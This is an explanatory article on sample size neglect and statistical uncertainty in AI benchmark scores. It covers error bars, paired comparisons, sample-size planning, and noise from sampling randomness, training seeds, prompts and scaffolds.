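# Sample size neglect in reading AI benchmark and evaluation results

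## What is sample size neglect, and why is a benchmark score a sample?

Sample size neglect is the habit of judging a result without allowing for the fact that small samples vary more than large ones. Psychologists described it in the early 1970s, in studies of how people reason about births, coin tosses and experiments. It matters in AI because developers and researchers compare models largely by benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions a model gets right. If a benchmark has a few dozen or a few hundred questions, another equally good set would have produced a somewhat different percentage. A reader who treats the score as exact may therefore see differences between models that don't exist.

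The classic illustration is a puzzle that Tversky and Kahneman gave to undergraduates in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). A town has two hospitals. The larger has about 45 births a day and the smaller about 15. About half of all babies are boys, though the share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days when more than 60% of the babies born are boys. Which hospital records more such days? Of the 95 students, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 chose the smaller.

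The correct answer is the smaller hospital. If each birth is like a fair coin toss, a hospital with 15 births a day will have more than 60% boys, meaning at least 10, on about 15% of days. A hospital with 45 births a day needs at least 28 boys, which happens on about 7% of days. Over a year, that is roughly 55 days for the smaller hospital and 25 for the larger one.

A second puzzle in the same paper is closer to reading test scores. Two thirds of the balls in an urn are one color and one third are another. One person draws 5 balls and finds 4 red and 1 white. A second person draws 20 and finds 12 red and 8 white. The second person has stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball doubles the odds in favor of "mostly red" and each white ball halves them, so the first person's surplus of three reds gives odds of 8 to 1, and the second person's surplus of four gives odds of 16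 to 1. Most people think the first person has much stronger evidence, because 80% is more striking than 60%.

### The law of small numbers and its critics

Tversky and Kahneman had named the underlying belief in a 1971 paper, "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers". The name plays on the law of large numbers, the theorem that a sample's average approaches the true average as the sample grows. They argued that people expect the average of a small sample to be close to the true average too. In their view, people judge how likely a sample is by how closely it resembles the population, and that resemblance does not depend on the sample's size.

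Professionals held the belief too. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, describe a question that Tversky and Kahneman put to researchers. They asked them to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate how likely a further group of 10 was to give a significant result by itself on a one-tailed test. Most of the researchers said about 85%. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, the chance is a little under half. Only 9 of 84 respondents gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

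Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer later pointed out, in *Intuitions About Sample Size* (1997), that psychologists had been setting two different tasks. In some studies, participants judged which of two single samples was likely to be nearer the truth, as when the hospital question is about one particular day. In others, they judged how widely averages scatter over many repeated samples, as when it is about a year of days. The median share of correct answers was 76% across six groups given the single-sample task. It was 33% across 29 groups given the repeated-sample task, the same as guessing among three options. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer concluded that people correctly sense that a larger sample gives a better estimate, but that this intuition does not by itself tell them how the scatter of averages shrinks with sample size. Although one experiment in their review found no difference between the tasks,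 the distinction explains much of the seemingly contradictory evidence.

Reading benchmarks draws on both abilities. Most people do well at comparisons such as whether a score from 1,000 questions deserves more trust than one from 30. But to judge whether a two-point lead would hold up on a new set of questions, they have to picture how much scores would vary across repeated tests, which people generally do poorly.

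Scientific training does not seem to eliminate sample size neglect. Bishop and colleagues gave 100 people who had studied life or social sciences at university a quiz that included six items on sample size. A fifth got none of the six right, and only two got more than four. The participants then played a training game in which they watched samples grow and decided when they had seen enough. They improved at the game, and 38% reported learning to wait for larger samples, but scores on a second version of the quiz did not rise.

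People can also trust large samples too little. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports experiments that paid participants for accuracy. The same people who expected short runs of coin flips to be more evenly balanced than they are also underestimated how reliably large samples come out close to even. A reader with both tendencies would trust a 30-question test too much and a 5,000-question test too little.

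### From a set of questions to a margin of error

The writers of a mathematics benchmark could have written other problems of the same kind and difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes any benchmark's items as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Statisticians call this imagined larger set a super-population, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its formulas for AI testing on it. We want to know the score a model would get on the whole set, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it, much as one day's births give an estimate of the share of boys among all births.

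The typical size of the error follows in a few steps. Suppose a model would answer a fraction p of the pool correctly. A question picked at random then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a result (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independently chosen questions divides the variance by n. Taking the square root returns the figure to the scale of the score and gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the value it estimates:

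standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so in practice people substitute the observed score. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from that score gives a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times, intervals computed this way would contain the true value 95% of the time. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points (80% is two percentage points above 78%), so the interval extends 3.5 points to either side. The table repeats the calculation for tests of other sizes.

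| Number of questions | Standard error (points) | Half-width of 95% interval (points) | Interval around a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 65.7% to 94.3% |
| 198 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 74.4% to 85.6% |
| 500 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 78.9% to 81.1% |

Most of these sizes come from real tests. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition that AI developers adopted as a benchmark, has two papers a year with 15 problems each, for a total of 30. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, has 500, and the MATH benchmark has 5,000. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many questions. The interval also varies with the score. It is widest at 50%, where 198 questions leave a margin of 7 points, and narrows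 toward 0% and 100%.

The margin in the top row is less reliable because the formula uses an approximation that works well for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how the approximation degrades, using simulated tests where they knew the true value. At 100 questions, intervals that should have captured the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The problem is clearest when a model gets every question right, because the formula then gives a margin of zero. For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 63% to 90% for 24 correct answers out of 30. This interval extends further below the 80% score than above it because there is more room below.

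### The objection that the questions are fixed

Some readers will object that there is no larger population of questions from which a benchmark is drawn. In their view, GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so if a model got 158 of them right, there is nothing left to estimate.

For some purposes, the test items are the whole population of interest, not a sample. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) discusses language models that screen articles for a literature review, where the articles under test can be the complete population. A team that wants to know how many relevant articles a model missed in its own review can count them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two more cases: a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the only aim is to learn those questions, and a set of important open problems, where the aim is to solve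 those particular problems.

The writers of most benchmarks, including the 198 science questions, already know the answers. People run models on these benchmarks to learn about something wider, such as skill at scientific reasoning, which also covers questions outside the test. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Even if each model would give the same answers on every run, the count of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 from the choice of questions alone, so a two-question lead is very weak evidence of which model is better.

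The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the two readings separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. When NIST analyzed results on GPQA Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simple formula above suits generalized accuracy. It gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, where the only uncertainty comes from models answering the same question differently on different runs.

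A harder version of the objection is that, even if the claim is about skill, nobody drew the questions at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for any of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. They give the example of AIME problems, which use numbers chosen to suit arithmetic without a calculator. A model's score on such problems is a poor guide to its performance with larger numbers, and a thousand more AIME problems would not help. So the super-population behind a benchmark is best understood as "more questions made in the same way". The confidence interval accounts only for luck in which of those questions made it into the test, and not for any gap between such questions and the skill readers have in mind, which is a reason to trust the score less than the interval suggests.

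### How often papers report uncertainty

In the largest survey of practice, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The survey excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it does not show how often product announcements use these methods.

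*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) examined 24 benchmarks, a smaller and more prominent group chosen mainly because they were in common use. For 14 of them, the developers had neither run the same model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. The other 10 met at least one of these criteria, a better rate than 16%, but the standard was looser because repeated runs alone were enough. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026), a post for ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, still describes the adoption of statistical methods as uneven, even though the tools exist.

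A result can be correct even if it is reported without an error bar. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that the 16% figure does not imply that all reported differences between models are noise. A 20-point lead on 1,000 questions is real even if nobody computed an interval for it.

A missing error bar also does not show that readers are biased. Authors may leave it out because reviewers do not ask for it or because other papers in the field omit it. A careful reader who knows the score and the number of questions can work out a rough interval in a few seconds. The evidence for bias comes from the psychology experiments, whose participants judged births, heights and coin flips. Bishop and colleagues tested people who had studied life or social sciences at university for at least one term, but those participants did not judge model scores either.

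There seems to be no published experiment on whether readers of benchmark scores neglect sample size. Researchers could easily run one by showing two groups the same pair of scores, 80% and 78%, and telling one group that the test had 200 questions and the other that it had 5,000. They would then ask both groups how likely the two models are to keep their order on a new set of questions. If readers neglect sample size, the two groups would give similar answers.

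## How should error bars be computed, and when is a gap between two models real?

A lead of 80% to 78% can be good evidence that one model is better or almost none, depending on how many questions the test has, whether they are related, and how often the two models fail on different ones. Miller, who works at Anthropic, uses an invented example to show how to account for these factors. Someone has to choose between two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and tests both on MATH, HumanEval (Python programming problems) and MGSM (school mathematics problems in several languages).

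| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

(The first table in Miller's paper misprints Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7%.)

Only the MATH difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because only its 95% interval excludes zero. The scores alone would favor Dreadnought, which wins two of the three tests, and by slightly wider margins. Two equally good models would still show a significant gap about 5% of the time.

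Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression and prefer Galleon, but the intervals don't fully support that preference. They show that Galleon is better at problems like those in MATH and leave the other two comparisons open. On HumanEval, Dreadnought could be as much as 7 points better, but 164 questions are too few to tell whether it is better at all.

### Questions that come in groups

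The simple formula for the standard error assumes the questions are independent, but MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others, so the 2,500 results contain less information than results on 2,500 unrelated problems.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

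clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model does better than its average on both questions in a pair, or worse on both, the product is positive and the error grows. If results within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If a model gets every group either all right or all wrong, each group counts as a single question.

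Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on MGSM and on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about each passage. The last column of the table shows how many unrelated questions would be equally informative, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Equivalent unrelated questions |
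|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is much less precise. Clustering also changes the MGSM result in the invented example, where Dreadnought's 2.7-point lead would be significant with ordinary standard errors of 0.9 points for each model but is not significant with clustered ones.

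### Comparing two models question by question

If we have only the two average scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For scores of 80% and 78% on 500 questions, that is about 2.6 points. The two-point lead is less than one standard error, so it is very weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

Usually, though, both models have answered the same questions. If the test happens to include many hard ones, both scores drop, and much of this shared luck disappears when we subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison. With dᵢ as the difference between the two models' scores on question i:

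paired standard error = √(variance of dᵢ / n)

When answers are simply right or wrong, dᵢ is 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 if they agree. The size of the error then depends mainly on how often the models disagree. Suppose A gets 400 of the 500 questions right and B gets 390. Several patterns of answers could produce those totals, including these two:

| Questions on which the models disagree | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the lead (points) | Lead ÷ standard error (z) | 95% interval for the lead |
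|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 1.7 | 1.2 | −1.3 to +5.3 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | +0.3 to +3.7 |

The lead is significant if z is above 1.96, so it is significant in the second case but not in the first, even though the published scores are identical. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. Twenty tosses split 15–5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, while 70 tosses split 40–30 or more unevenly about 28% of the time.

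A reader who sees only the two averages cannot tell these cases apart. Miller recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error, and the correlation between the models' scores across questions. The correlation is about 0.58 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Miller's invented models have correlations between 0.37 and 0.64, a range that includes the first case. A correlation of 0.88 would be more plausible for two versions of the same model.

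### Reading the bars on a chart

The gap between two models can be significant even when their 95% intervals overlap, so the many readers who treat overlapping error bars as a tie can be wrong. In the 500-question example, the intervals run from 76.5% to 83.5% and from 74.4% to 81.6%. They overlap for most of their length, but with 20 disagreements the lead is significant.

A gap can be significant despite overlapping intervals even when the models are tested on different questions, so pairing is only part of the explanation. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 3.92 (2 × 1.96) times the standard error of each score. But the standard error of the gap is only √2 times that of each score, so the gap is significant at 2.77 (1.96 × √2) times the standard error of each score. On 500 questions with scores near 80%, gaps between about 5 and 7 points are significant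 although the intervals overlap. When two 95% intervals just touch, equally good models would show a gap at least that large only about 0.6% of the time.

Readers can make the opposite mistake with bars that show one standard error. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. If two of them just touch, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time, so a small space between the bars is weak evidence that the models differ.

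In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that AI companies mostly plot one standard error when they plot error bars at all, often without labeling them. The only report he found with 95% intervals was from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He advises readers to roughly double one-standard-error bars. In his opening example, GPT-5.5 seems to be the clear winner until the bars are doubled and its bar overlaps the others. The overlap makes its lead less certain, but does not show that the models are tied.

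### How many questions does it take to detect a gap?

A result that is not significant may only mean that the test was too small. Before running a test, evaluators can work out its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that it will usually detect. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time. When each model answers each question once, Miller's formula for the number of questions is:

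n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² + σ_B²) / δ²

In this formula, δ is the true gap and ω² measures how much the difference between the models' chances of success varies from question to question. σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness in each model's answers. The observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would fall below the threshold half the time. The true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

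Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation assumes a paired comparison on independent questions, with ω² equal to 1/9 and no randomness in the answers. Miller takes the 1/9 from an example in which each model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Those inputs actually give 1/12, which would lower the requirement to about 727 questions.

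The assumption of no randomness matters more. It holds if evaluators can read the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. If they see only one right or wrong answer per question, σ_A² and σ_B² are each 1/6 in Miller's example, and the number of questions required rises to between 3,600 and 3,900.

The formula is simpler for right-or-wrong answers because the three variances together roughly equal the share of questions on which the models disagree. The number of questions needed is then about 7.85 × (share of disagreements)/δ². The requirement of 3,600 or more corresponds to disagreement on at least 42% of questions. Models scoring 80% and 78% could disagree that often only if they never failed the same question. If they disagree on 14%, as in the case with 70 disagreements, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,200 questions. Miller's advice is about right for such a pair,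 although the assumptions behind it do not fit. The next table gives the minimum detectable effect, found by rearranging the formula.

| Number of questions | Models disagree on 10% | Models disagree on 20% | Models disagree on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 12.6 points |
| 500 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |

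Miller's figure for 198 questions is 13.2 points, which falls to 7.5 if each model answers every question ten times. These figures apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. Someone who picks the largest of many gaps needs a stricter threshold.

### Do the formulas work for small tests?

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues argue that many specialized benchmarks are too small to rely on it. In their basic simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

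The 92.5% success rate of the textbook 95% intervals at 100 questions is an average over weak, middling and strong models. By exact calculation, the rate is about 94% for a model whose true score is 50%, but only 88% for one whose true score is 95%, so the formula is least reliable for models that get nearly every question right.

When Bowyer and colleagues analyzed results from a real 20-question test of tool use, the formula gave zero-width intervals for perfect scores. The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same flaw. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, so if all 20 answers are correct, every new sample is perfect too.

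The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true score instead of the observed one. It includes a possible score if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, the result is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the method moves the center of the interval toward 50%, as if the model had answered about four extra questions and got half right.

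A Bayesian interval gives nearly the same result. Bowyer and colleagues first treat every true score as equally likely, then update on the answers. After 20 correct answers out of 20, the probability that the true score is below x is x²¹. This equals 2.5% at x = 83.9%, the lower end of the interval.

The same arithmetic applies to failure rates. If a model behaves safely in 20 out of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%.

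The choice of method hardly matters for a single score on a test with several hundred questions. At 80% on 500 questions, both ends of the Wilson interval are only about 0.2 points lower than those of the textbook interval. The difference is larger in Anglin's example of 88% on 30 items, where the textbook interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they decline to name an exact cutoff. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and works for any number of questions, so it is a good default for right-or-wrong scores.

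Comparisons between models need more care, because even a large test can contain few disagreements. Suppose two models disagree on only 16 of 500 questions, and A wins 12 of them. The paired formula gives a z of 2.0, which is just significant. But 16 fair coin tosses split 12–4 or more unevenly about 8% of the time, so the formula overstates the evidence. For small paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions.

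Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave too narrow an interval on small tests, and they knew of no ready-made alternative outside Bayesian statistics. Anglin has since shown that conventional formulas can give accurate intervals for grouped data if they use the equivalent number of independent items in place of the number of items, and a multiplier larger than 1.96 when there are few groups.

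These criticisms change how evaluators should calculate an interval on a small test. Miller's broader advice to allow for related questions, compare models on the same questions and plan the size of a test still holds, and matters most when data are scarce.

### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to ask for error bars, but they leave the choice of method open. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark testing and invited comments, as it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An international network that includes NIST's AI center and the UK AI Security Institute built on that draft in its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). The network tells evaluators to report uncertainty, for example with standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals.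 It also recommends choosing the number of questions by power analysis, the kind of calculation behind Miller's sample-size formula. The document does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives evaluators no rule for deciding when one model is better than another.

Both agencies have also developed more elaborate methods. NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty. This gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required extra assumptions about the data. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, describes the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian framework for tests with several levels of grouping. When the institute used it to compare two models across several subject areas, it found differences similar to those from standard t-tests.

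## How much does a score move when the model stays the same?

A model's score can change between two runs on the same questions. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Wang, a researcher at Meta, calls the resulting variation prediction noise. Data noise is the variation that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. The two variances add up:

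total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose two models each score 50% on 100 questions. The first always gets the same half right, while the second has a 50% chance on every question. If both take the same test again, the first scores exactly 50%, while the second's score has a standard deviation of 5 points. On a new set of 100 similar questions, both scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is all data noise for the first model and all prediction noise for the second.

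Evaluators who report only the spread across repeated runs miss data noise, because every run uses the same questions. They would report no uncertainty for the first model. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of one model. It warns against using these standard deviations to judge whether two models differ, because they omit the main source of uncertainty. Wang criticizes the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone.

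### Comparing every pair of models

Wang measured both kinds of noise on real benchmarks by collecting results on individual questions and making a paired comparison for every pair of models. This "all-pairs" method covered more than 100,000 pairs.

On most benchmarks, the total noise in the gap between two models was predictable from their accuracy. The standard error of the gap was roughly equal to the standard error of one model's score, so a significant lead has to be about as large as the margin of error for one score. For scores near 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points, and a gap of about 3.5 points is significant. The rule assumes one answer per question and a typical pair of models. It fails for models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice tests, where the gap is noisier.

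Wang also found that prediction noise in the gap is usually larger than data noise. Pairing cancels most of the data noise between models of similar ability, but not the random part of each model's answers, which is independent of the other's. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore make a paired comparison much more sensitive. Wang's example is the 164-question HumanEval, with models that score about 50%:

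| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

### How much do repeated answers help?

If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is:

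variance of the score = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

Repeated answers to each question shrink only the second term, the prediction variance. In Miller's example, where chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance with one answer per question is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

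For 198 questions, Miller gives a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. It would be about 10.5 points with two answers per question and 9 with four, and even unlimited answers would leave it at 6.6. With 1,980 different questions answered once each, it would be about 4 points. New questions therefore lower the minimum detectable effect more than repeated answers do, but repeats are useful when nobody can write more questions.

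Analysts should average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error across the 198 averages. Treating the 1,980 answers as if they came from separate questions would make the interval for one model's score about half as wide as it should be.

Enough repeats can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough repeats will show that the second is better, whether or not a one-point difference matters.

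### Why not turn the randomness off?

Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at that setting.

Wang starts with a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of success are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always succeeds on questions where its chance was above 50% and always fails where it was below. The prediction variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for one answer per question is still 1/4, and averaging several answers per question can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise was larger at a temperature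 of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was similar.

Changing the temperature can also change the expected score. If the chances of a correct answer in Miller's example run from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0.

### Repeated runs of agents and mathematics tests

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much SWE-bench Verified scores vary between identical runs. They tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

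The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points at that score, so about half of the variance is prediction noise, the variation between runs, and the rest is data noise.

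Temperature 0 did not make the runs identical. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group and order calculations, and a tiny difference can change which word is most probable. Two runs of one agent at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens (words or word fragments). One then searched a single file and eventually put its code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. Temperature 0 also lowered another agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

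Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for prediction noise, which is the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. That many runs can therefore show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not whether it would also be better on other, similar tasks.

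Scores on small mathematics tests vary more. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their tests. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation for 30 independent right-or-wrong answers cannot exceed about 9 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

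In later measurements, scores varied less when they averaged more answers per problem. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points on the 2024 AIME with eight answers per problem. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32. The models differ, but the drop is about what theory predicts, since four times as many answers should halve the standard deviation. The same rule implies a standard deviation of nearly 6 points with one answer per problem.

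Even sampling 32 answers per problem doesn't remove the noise that comes from the choice of problems in a 30-problem test. Gkountouras and colleagues compared a model's AIME scores before and after training on other problems and found a rise of 7.0 points. Their 95% interval, which accounts for the choice of problems, ran from 3.3 to 11.0.

### Training the model again

A random seed also affects training, for example by setting the order in which a model sees its training data. Training again with another seed produces a new model, whose score can be very different. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports scores of 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, a 500-problem mathematics test, for three models trained the same way with different seeds. By comparison, scores from repeated runs of one fixed model typically varied by only about 0.6 points on large tests.

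In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and built five more sets of training data to try to raise accuracy. Late in the project, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs for each method.

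Training noise can be smaller. Across three training runs, Gkountouras and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.3 points on 83 competition problems and 1.7 points on the 30-problem AIME. Someone choosing between two released models can ignore training noise, because each model's weights are already fixed, but a claim that one training method beats another requires several training runs of each.

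### Choices that push scores up or down

Adding questions to a test reduces the random noise in a model's score, but not the effect of a choice, such as prompt format, that helps or hurts the model across the whole test. If a prompt format lowers the score by 5 points on average, a test with ten times as many questions will only measure the lower score more precisely.

#### Prompts

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing a prompt's formatting without changing its meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's score by up to 76 points. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving both the same prompt did not guarantee a fair comparison.

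More recent models are less fragile, but small changes to the prompt still move their scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks and other changes that didn't affect the correct answer. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging changes to the words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. The largest average drop for any model was about 21 points. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, although that includes swaps between models that were nearly tied.

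Romanou and colleagues estimate that prompt changes account for up to about half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. This is an upper limit because they ran each version of the prompt only once, so they could not separate the prompt's effect from prediction noise.

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmark tests, found less sensitivity when it tried different prompt templates and temperatures on GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs with the same settings varied by a similar amount. The two results do not conflict, because Epoch AI changed the instructions around clean questions, whereas many of the changes in *Brittlebench* damaged the text of the questions.

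#### Scaffolds and providers

The scaffold often matters more than the prompt. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, a difference much too large to be random noise.

An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and that one ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. If an evaluator counts such failures as wrong answers, the score partly reflects the host's errors.

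#### Hardware

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing resource settings, with the same scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allocation, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

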